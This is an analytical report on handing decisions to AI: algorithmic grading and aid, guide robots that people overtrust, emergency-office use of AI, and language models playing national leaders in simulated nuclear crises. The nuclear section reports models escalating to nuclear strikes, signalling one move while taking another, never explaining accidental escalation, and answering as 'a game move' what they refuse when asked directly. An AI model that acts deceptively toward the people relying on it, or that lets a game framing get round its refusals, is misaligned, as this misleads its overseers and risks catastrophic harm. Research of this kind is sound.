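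People whom Novissi wrongly rejected were also much less likely than English pupils to know about the mistake. To prove it, an investigator would have had to measure what the person's household consumed and then do the same for people who were paid. The household survey that collected such data took about three hours per home. An English pupil only had to compare the grade on the results slip with the one the teacher had submitted. Ofqual had also published its formula in detail, so critics could work out within hours why a particular school had done badly. This openness probably helped to end the scheme, which is a good argument for openness if the faults were real. But a government that wanted to avoid protest could instead choose a system whose errors nobody can check.

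The other big difference was that England had a ready fallback. The teachers' grades covered every pupil, and the government could adopt them in an afternoon. Togo could have returned to paying whole districts, but the researchers estimated that this would have missed more of the poor. England also had more options at the start. Germany held its school-leaving exams that spring, and England had nearly five months between cancelling its exams and results day, which was long enough to test the formula publicly on real pupils' cases or to set up an appeal for outliers before the grades went out.

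The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that all four UK nations had set exam grades using broadly similar methods, mixing teachers' judgements with past results. The Royal Statistical Society wrote in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* that exam regulators had to abandon these methods because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The failure had effects beyond schools. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation warned that public bodies now risked a backlash "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be".

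A model can be right about totals and still wrong about the individual people its decisions affect. The Office for Statistics Regulation wanted public bodies to learn from 2020 rather than give up on models. In England, the most useful preparation would have been a record of pupils' work during the year that teachers and any appeal panel could have checked. In Togo, it would have been a register, which the country lacked and the government planned to start building in 2022.

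## AI in evacuation and disaster response

A person following a guide robot out of a smoke-filled building has seconds to question its directions, and often nothing to check them against, whereas England's pupils had days to protest against their calculated grades. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged such an evacuation and described it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

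The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and did not tell them the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

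In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it navigate badly. Another 16 people took part in small follow-up studies of worse failures. Experimenters told some of them that the robot had broken down, and for others it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Robinette says that every volunteer followed the robot. But by his count for all 42 participants, reported in R&D World, 37 followed the robot, two waited and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up studies still did what the robot indicated.

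The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency, but there are less troubling explanations. The smoke was in the hallway people had come in through, so they might have looked for another way out even without a robot to follow. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that nobody would lead them into a fire. Only 13 people in the main experiment saw the robot make mistakes, and although all 13 followed it, the true rate could be as low as about 79 percent.

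A hidden researcher steered the robot, so the experiment tested how readily people rely on a machine, not how well any AI can run an evacuation.

In later work from the same group, people obeyed the robots much less. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual version in which people took part remotely. Either one robot led them all the way to an exit, or a series of robots pointed the way. The table shows how many followed.

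| What the participant had seen | One robot leading | Robots pointing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, seeing other people flee reduced obedience twice as much as the robot's own mistake did. Robinette's participants had no crowd to watch, so his result may apply best to people who are alone. But remote participants are in no danger, and Wagner says his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had mixed results. He knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation, and about 12 percent of the people followed it.

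People can also die because they trust an evacuation robot too little. Six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993, some people were still at their desks. A robot that could get them to leave would have been useful even if it could direct them to only one exit.

### Time pressure and AI advice

Everyone in Robinette's experiment faced the alarm, so we cannot separate the effect of haste from the effects of smoke, lights and the robot's label. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied only the viewing time. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

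| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People who had less time changed their answers more often, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the system. But their first answers were also wrong more often, so the system disagreed with them more. Because the system was nearly always right, the share of first answers that were wrong is roughly the share it disagreed with. With 2 seconds, people were wrong 37.2 percent of the time and changed 17.7 percent of their answers, which means they changed their answer in about 48 percent of disagreements. With 10 seconds, they did so in about 46 percent. By this estimate, time pressure made people less accurate but hardly more likely to defer to the system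 when it disagreed with them.

The results are less clear for cases where the system was wrong. Its advice then reduced participants' accuracy by 44 percent at the shortest viewing time and 31 percent at the longest. The difference was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two such mistakes at each viewing time. An earlier version with an easier set of faces found no significant effect of time pressure. In every condition, people with the system's help did worse than the system alone, because they also overruled it when it was right.

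Other recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, an index of how far 28 participants moved towards the AI's answer rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, had military cadets and officers act as drone operators deciding whether to bomb a position. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made participants more likely to make those mistakes, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

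*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on AI under time pressure. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. The paper suggests that people in a hurry may stick with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's recommendation or their own judgment. An emergency office could therefore ask a duty officer to write down her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation. This may slow her down, because another study described in the paper found that people under pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first.

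*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust", citing Hua and colleagues among others, but that is too strong for AI advice in emergencies. Results on the effect of higher stakes are also mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less and overrode it more. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deferred more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

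*Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real emergency, although it did not vary time. The researchers left 25 people without first-aid training beside a mannequin pumping fake blood from its shoulder. Their only help was an early version of ChatGPT playing a 911 call taker. Twenty failed to control the bleeding, but they trusted the AI about as much as the five who succeeded did. Their average trust score was 18.6 on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with 18 for those five.

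Participants never told ChatGPT what they needed and seldom asked it anything. One woman said that the victim was not breathing, and several exchanges later ChatGPT told her to keep monitoring the breathing. ChatGPT did give 24 of the 25 participants the right basic advice, which was to press on the wound, but those who failed often didn't press firmly or long enough. Grace and colleagues ran no sessions with a human call taker, so nobody knows how many participants would have failed even with one. The sessions took place in early 2024, and newer models would probably give better instructions, but callers might still not notice bad ones.

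### What emergency offices have handed over

The US Energy Department appears to have gone further than most. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, the department has used software from Dataminr since January 2025 to report incidents around its sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The department's inventory lists the AI as working "in place of a large team" needed for "coding and development", which suggests that it did not replace emergency staff. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, took the team to mean employees who would otherwise have built and staffed a similar system in-house.

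The software finds news of incidents and passes it on to staff, so it influences what they know about. Nothing in the inventory suggests that it decides how to respond. The department published nothing on how it manages the risks and did not answer FedScoop's questions, so outsiders cannot judge how many incidents the software misses.

Much of the other use is unofficial. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic he had made with a chatbot, showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The graphic was wrong. Grist learned of it from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard about it from a meteorologist. She said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and the chatbot had done what he asked. Her account includes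 no reports of harm.

Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but the specialists Grist interviewed were certain that many employees use it anyway, often through personal or free accounts. This is an informed impression, not a count. If they are right, official inventories understate AI use, and an office that forbids the tools has no procedure for checking their output.

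Authorised uses are more cautious. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws on workshops with American emergency managers. It reports that AI has helped plan evacuation routes, improve forecasts and get information out faster, but that most managers remain wary. The table separates five functions that people often lump together as "AI in disaster response".

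| Function | Examples | Does the system decide or advise? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Picking out incidents from a stream of messages, or issuing an alert when a preset condition is met | It decides what staff see, and sometimes whether an alert goes out |
| Prediction | Forecasting a flood or the spread of a wildfire | It advises |
| Drafting | Writing a public alert or a situation report | It advises, provided that somebody checks the text before sending it |
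| Allocation | Planning shelters, stockpiles or debris removal | It usually advises |
| Command | Ordering an evacuation or sending a crew into danger | People decide, and AI at most advises |

None of these accounts describes an AI system that orders evacuations or directs rescuers on its own authority. AI has mostly taken over the reading and writing that come before a decision, which still matters because officials cannot act on reports they never see. Togo's pandemic aid scheme is an exception in how it allocated aid, since its model in effect chose who was paid.

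### The European academies' review

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) summarises what AI can and cannot do in a crisis. SAPEA, a group of European science academies that advises the European Commission, produced it at the request of the Commission's emergency centre, which coordinates disaster aid between countries. Eight experts wrote the review in under six months, instead of the usual nine to twelve. It concentrates on preparing for crises and responding to them, and covers methods from flood forecasting to language models. It leaves out systems that follow fixed rules and do not learn, and mostly leaves out robots.

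The experts concluded that AI is best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as environmental monitoring, early warning, estimating damage from satellite images and sorting social media posts. Such tasks are typical of frequent disasters like floods, wildfires and droughts. They judged AI not yet well suited to situations that are new, highly varied or lacking suitable training data, or to decisions that involve moral choices. In a flood, for example, AI might estimate how many houses are under water, but people should decide which of two villages gets the only boat.

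The evidence is stronger for some of these tasks than for others. A weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather, but SAPEA points out that questions about human behaviour or vulnerability have no such objective answer. Crisis management also lacks medicine's long tradition of randomised trials. The experts declined to rate tools by maturity because a program that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another with different sensors or a different flood history.

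They offered the Commission an unranked list of policy options rather than a single plan. One is a European framework for preparing data before a crisis, so that agencies don't have to negotiate access during one. Others are teaching crisis staff how AI works, setting benchmarks for testing it, and settling who is legally responsible when an operation crosses borders or involves a private company. They also suggested making Europe less dependent on outside suppliers.

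The review's position that AI should support human judgment rather than replace it was partly a starting assumption, which the experts list among their "deliberate positioning choices". The position may well be right, but the review should not count as independent evidence that people decide better than machines in every crisis task.

### Understaffed offices and bad human warnings

People make fatal mistakes in this work too. In early 2018, a few weeks after a large wildfire, heavy rain threatened to cause mudslides in Montecito, California. Santa Barbara County told everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once, but many thought the notice was optional or did not want to leave home twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people and injured more than 160. Grist also reports that when a wildfire led two neighbouring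 Californian counties to issue evacuation notices in 2016, one called the evacuation "voluntary" and the other called it "mandatory". According to Wagner, loudspeaker announcements during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center told people to go back to their desks.

Many emergency offices have few staff, and some rarely send alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described an official who last sent an alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical cloud approaching while the phone rings and the radio blares. He thought an AI would probably write a better message than that official.

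Grist tested AI rewriting on a real alert from a New Mexico county where a river was flooding. The original told people to evacuate but did not identify the sender or the area to evacuate. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher, put it through a model from the startup EM1, which within seconds produced a version that corrected the format and told people not to walk or drive through floodwater. The new version had blanks for the location of the flooding, the area to evacuate and the source of updates, which someone in the county still had to fill in.

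EM1's executives say their model is already better than almost any human emergency manager, but they are selling it, and Sutton's own research went into it. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with the company, but none uses the model to automate severe-weather alerts.

The best results for automation come from first aid. A team led by researchers in San Diego built ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through resuscitation, and compared its instructions with those of dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, ChatCPR covered 100 percent of the basic steps, while the dispatchers covered 85 percent. On more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, ChatCPR scored 99 percent and the dispatchers 63 percent. In simulated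 cases, general-purpose chatbots averaged 90 percent on the basic steps and 70 percent on the advanced ones.

ChatCPR outperformed trained people doing their actual job by a large margin. But the developers ran the test themselves, built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials, and scored it against official guidelines. The callers in the recordings never heard its advice, so the test couldn't show whether they would have followed it correctly. In the mannequin experiment, nearly everyone heard the instruction to press on the wound, and most still failed. The developers present ChatCPR as a support for dispatchers and want trials in real conditions.

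When AI is used for public alerts, most of the time saved may come from drafting, so a person can still check each alert before it is sent. If an official needs 20 minutes to write an alert, but a program can draft one in a minute and the official can check it in four, using the program saves 15 minutes. Sending the draft unchecked would save four more minutes but risk telling the wrong town to evacuate. Dale wants his own county to have a chatbot draft alerts and a person check and send them.

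A narrow form of pre-delegation makes sense when nobody is on duty. If the only official is asleep and takes two hours to reach, waiting for a person's approval delays the alert by far more than four minutes. An alert could instead go out automatically when a river gauge passes a level that the county has chosen, which requires a sensor and a rule but not necessarily AI. Automatic alerts should be rare, because faster and easier alerts could add to the "warning fatigue" that Sutton saw in Montecito.

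The argument from understaffing is weakened by the fact that the offices that most need AI's help are often the least able to check its work. Someone inexperienced and in a hurry may miss a bad draft that an experienced manager could spot, as the hurricane graphic suggests. Extra staff at a regional centre to check drafts for several counties might help more than better software, though a county that can't afford staff may find the software easier to get.

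### Disasters unlike the training data

A model trained on past events learns which signs went with which outcomes. If those patterns don't hold in a new disaster, the model may still give an answer that looks no different from its others. For example, a flood model trained on rivers that rise after rain might be unable to account for a dam that fails on a dry day.

Average accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose a county tests a program on 1,000 past decisions about which streets to evacuate. Of these, 990 come from ordinary floods, and the program gets 95 percent of them right. The other 10 come from a dam failure, and it gets four right. Its overall score is about 94 percent, and would be only 0.4 percentage points lower if it had gotten all 10 wrong. But if another dam fails, every decision will be about a dam failure, and the program will be right only about 40 percent of the time.

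Guide robots could also rely on an outdated map. Wagner assumes that a robot will need a map of the building and its exits. If construction or the fire has closed a corridor since the map was made, the robot could in the worst case lead people to an exit that no longer exists, and most of Robinette's volunteers would presumably have followed it.

People also misjudge new situations, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. But a resident who sees water coming from an unexpected direction can call emergency officials, who can then abandon the plan. A forecasting program can use her report only if it was designed to accept one. Large language models accept reports in ordinary words and are trained on accounts of far more kinds of disaster than any flood model, so they may cope better with an unfamiliar one. However, they can also produce a convincing map from very little information.

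Developers can add simulated disasters to the training data, which is often the only option when real examples are rare or testing would endanger people. SAPEA supports this within limits, but warns that generative models can break down if developers keep training them on generated data. Simulation also covers only the disasters that somebody thought to simulate. Testers could estimate accuracy more realistically by holding back a whole type of disaster, such as every dam failure, from the training data and reporting the program's results on that type separately.

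### Lost power and networks

Many AI tools need electricity, a working network and a distant data centre, and an earthquake or hurricane can cut off all three in the area that most needs help. These failures are linked. For example, a backup internet line is little use if it crosses the same collapsed bridge as the main line. SAPEA says that tools for crises must withstand disruption to communications, and that those used in the field must be rugged. Research on guide robots often assumes easier conditions, and Wagner lists a building's Wi-Fi among the things that simplify the task.

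A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one because the program keeps working with whatever data still arrives, which makes the failure less obvious. If the screen goes dark, staff know they have to manage without it and can start improvising, as people often do in disasters.

Suppose a program sends pumps to the district with the most calls for help. The north makes 400 calls over a working network. The south needs just as much help, but 95 percent of its calls fail, so only 20 get through. The program sends the pumps north because it treats the missing calls as a sign of safety, whereas Perimeter and the Patriot batteries treated silence as a sign of an enemy. A designer could reduce the error by showing which phone masts are down and marking the south as unknown instead of quiet.

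Satellites and drones can fill some of the gaps, but they often don't measure what rescuers need to know. SAPEA gives the example of a satellite picture that shows how far a flood has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe water. Someone has to go and look to find that out, or get a radio to people there.

Developers can also put smaller models on local machines with their own power supply, much as NASA's partners have done with a medical assistant that works without a link to Earth. A local model still needs current information, because a copy loaded last month won't show which roads the storm has closed. Staff need to remember how to work without AI. Hawley found that Patriot crews lost skills they no longer practised, and an office that has drafted every alert with AI for five years may be slow to write one by hand during a power cut. Wagner wants evacuation robots tested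 every year like other emergency equipment, and on the same day an office could hold a drill in which staff switch off the software and run the response from a paper map.

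## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

No government can stage a nuclear war to test how an AI system would handle it, so researchers have had language models play the leaders in invented crises. A program gives the model a written description of the situation, and the model replies with a decision. The program then works out the consequences and prompts the model for its next decision.

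Nobody approves or vetoes the model's choices, so these games test full automation, which no nuclear-armed state publicly proposes for launch decisions. They can show what a model tends to choose when it decides alone and how its choices change with the situation, but not whether a president would take its advice.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

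The two fictional countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons, while Beta has a bigger army and a leader described in his profile as unpredictable. On each turn a model goes through four steps.

1. It assesses the crisis, the opponent and its own judgment.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it will do (the signal).
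4. It chooses what it will actually do (the action), which can be different.

Both sides choose at the same time, and each then sees what the other announced and did. The 30 possible actions come from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist of the 1960s. Payne numbered the actions for his analysis but gave the models only descriptions. The table lists some of the actions.

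| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical nuclear strikes |
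| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Give a final warning and prepare a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead wins the game. The program also makes between 5 and 15 percent of actions at the nuclear levels accidentally go one to three steps further than the model chose. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was an accident.

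### What the 95 percent counts

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) first says that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the games, but later quotes Payne as saying that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent.

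In 20 of the paper's 21 games, both sides sent nuclear signals, at 125 or above. Also in 20 games, at least one side took an action at 450 or above, which Payne labels tactical use. The exception to the second count was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

Neither label is quite right. At the lowest level of nuclear signaling, a side only announces that it is considering the weapons, which is milder than threatening a strike. The "tactical use" count covers everything above 450, including the threats at 850 and 950. The paper mentions three occasions when a side made such a strategic threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these were in separate games and neither side used nuclear weapons later, the models used them in 17 games rather than 20. Axios was therefore roughly right, and nuclear use was very common on either count.

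The share of games with nuclear use makes it look more frequent than it was, because a single strike is enough for a game to count. The two sides made 658 choices, or about 31 per game. Excluding final turns, an appendix lists only 28 actions at 450 or above. Even if both sides' final actions in every game were also at that level, the total would be 70, so between 4 and 11 percent of all choices reached it. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching that level, 96 percent of games with 31 choices would include at least one that did.

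### Differences between the models

The next table shows how often each model reached the four levels. Each has 14 entries, because a model that played itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signal (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

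Sixteen of the 21 games included an action at 850 or above, but all-out strategic attacks happened only three times. Gemini chose one deliberately on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 chose 950 once and 725 once, and an accident turned each into a strategic attack. The action at 725 already involved several nuclear strikes, which GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne concludes that the models treated total annihilation as the critical threshold, whereas human leaders since 1945 have treated any nuclear use that way.

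No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. That could be called a withdrawal, so Payne's statement that the models never withdrew is a little too strong, but they never gave up anything they had held at the start.

Nuclear action seldom made an opponent back down, whichever of the reported figures is right. The paper reports that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, it gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) applies the 25 percent figure to tactical use, and Axios repeats this.

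The models also differed in how well their signals predicted their actions. Claude's signals matched its actions 84 percent of the time at the lowest levels, but between 200 and 500 its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time. Some of its explanations presented unpredictability as a deliberate tool, though that may partly echo the profile of Beta's leader. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions about three-quarters of the time, and when they didn't, it more often did less than it had announced.

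Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider explaining them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Two governments that had automated their crisis decisions might also mistake accidents for deliberate escalation, with no official on either side calling the other to check.

### What a deadline changed

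Nine games had no stated deadline, only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory would win. The models had this information from the start. Half of these twelve games ended well before the deadline because one side had taken a winning lead. The win counts in the table below exclude games a model played against itself.

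| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more than the others under a deadline. Its median peak escalation in a game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between threatening cities and a final warning. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Claude lost more games with a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. Only one of the three models clearly became more aggressive, so these results don't show that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive.

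The samples are small. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a difference in GPT-5.2's wins at least this large about 6 percent of the time. The evidence that its nuclear behaviour changed is stronger. It reached 450 in one of six open-ended entries and in all eight with a deadline, a difference that chance would produce about 0.3 percent of the time.

The timing of GPT-5.2's strikes also suggests that the deadline influenced them. In one scenario, a race for mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched the strikes at 725 that became a strategic attack. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less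 than it announced. GPT-5.2's long record of restraint gave Gemini little indication of what it would do as time ran out, much as the Patriot crews' experience against heavy missile attacks had prepared them badly for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

A deadline can have this effect on a player whose aims stay the same. Suppose winning is worth V and a catastrophe costs C. A losing side that strikes now has a chance w of winning and a chance k of causing a catastrophe, while s is its chance of recovering if it waits. It strikes if

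wV − kC > sV

With invented values of 10 for V, 15 for C, 50 percent for w and 20 percent for k, striking is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the side still has a 40 percent chance of recovering (s), waiting is worth 4, so it waits. On the last turn s is zero, so waiting is worth nothing and the side strikes.

Payne suspects that training also played a part. Developers train models on human ratings that reward harmless answers, and he thinks this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute prohibition. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The formula explains why GPT-5.2 struck when it did, and training might explain why it held back so long in games where Claude did not.

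Neither explanation involves haste. A person under time pressure has less time to look at the evidence, as in Hua and colleagues' face-matching test, but GPT-5.2 did not have to answer any faster in the deadline games. The deadline was text in its prompt and a rule about who would win.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which makes the effect of the deadline hard to isolate. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The prompt for the first-strike scenario said that failing to act pre-emptively "means certain destruction", and another said that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders and that "all options must be considered". Language like that could push a model towards nuclear weapons even without a deadline. The minerals race is better evidence of a deadline effect, because its prompt mentions neither national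 survival nor nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. Payne adds that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that did not enforce the deadline, though he gives no figures for them. The deadline probably did matter, but measuring how much would require running each scenario many times with and without one.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

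In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI published a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by specialists. They changed the country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times. Half the scenarios were about escalation and required the model to pick one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

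ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its escalation answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both are Chinese models. Picking at random would give 40 percent. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The 2 percent figure counts answers and the 95 percent figure counts games, which accounts for perhaps half of the gap between them. A model with a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would do so at least once in about 47 percent of games with 31 independent decisions. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. A model in the benchmark answers one question about a crisis, while in the tournament it faces an escalating opponent, loses territory, and gains ground by taking the more forceful action.

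The studies agree on other points. Models differ considerably in a crisis, and Gemini went to extremes in both studies. In the benchmark, a newer version chose no escalation more often than any other model (58 percent) and also chose nuclear use most often (1.9 percent). Wording that added pressure also affected some models' choices. Jensen and colleagues did not test deadlines, but they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. GPT-5.2 moved in the same direction as in Payne's deadline games, but by much less.

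The benchmark's most important finding for delegation is that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same system the same question and get different advice about a nuclear threat. Repeating the question would expose this instability, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily a cautious one. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

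The country a model led affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last round of a fixed crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

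### Older models and human experts

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an earlier wargame among invented nations in 2024. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes the models as off-the-shelf. Axios lists early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama 2, in what appears to be the same experiment.

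Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and human national-security experts play a game about a crisis between the United States and China, a comparison that the newer studies lack. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive and change with the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so we can't learn from it whether experts would have been slower than a model to use nuclear weapons.

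The newer models seem to play more coherently. The models in Payne's study predicted their opponents' moves, often accurately, and gave reasons that drew on many earlier turns, whereas Rivera's team could find no reliable pattern in the older models' behavior. But the benchmark shows that the instability remains. The jump from rare nuclear use in 2024 to near-universal use in 2026 doesn't show that models have become more dangerous, because the rules, the options and the length of the games also changed.

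### How well the games represent a real crisis

Payne's rules reward force. A model that concedes ground while its opponent advances moves closer to defeat, and it earns nothing for reaching a settlement that both sides could accept. A side loses some of its forces in nuclear combat, but the score does not include civilian deaths. Payne tells models in the alliance scenario that backing down will look like weakness, and tells those in the first-strike scenario that success requires nuclear action. A model that escalates under these rules may simply be playing well, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of what it would do if asked to end a real war.

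Still, all three models played under the same rules and behaved differently, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the others by holding back. Payne also had each model play both countries, and it showed the same tendencies on either side.

Models also respond differently when the task is presented as a game. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A simulation may therefore overstate how readily a commercial chatbot would recommend a strike to someone who was clearly asking about a real one. But refusals would offer little protection if staff were used to describing their problems as exercises, or if a military customer had bought a version that refused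 less often.

A more serious gap is that no humans played the game. The tournament's rate of nuclear use is enormous by historical standards, but people in real crises faced real deaths, including their own. The fair comparison would be with officers or students playing the same game for the same points, and some of them would surely use nuclear weapons too. Until somebody runs that comparison, we can't say how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the game. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to their test, and they want experts to take it.

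In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract contests like Payne's offer "limited insights" into real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more specific wars, such as one over Taiwan in 2030, and supplied the model with doctrine and historical cases. Nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war. It usually stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than victories, though Keay gives no rates. These results are closer to GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline than his title suggests. He says exercises with human players reached similar conclusions, but he had built insights from such exercises into the simulations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

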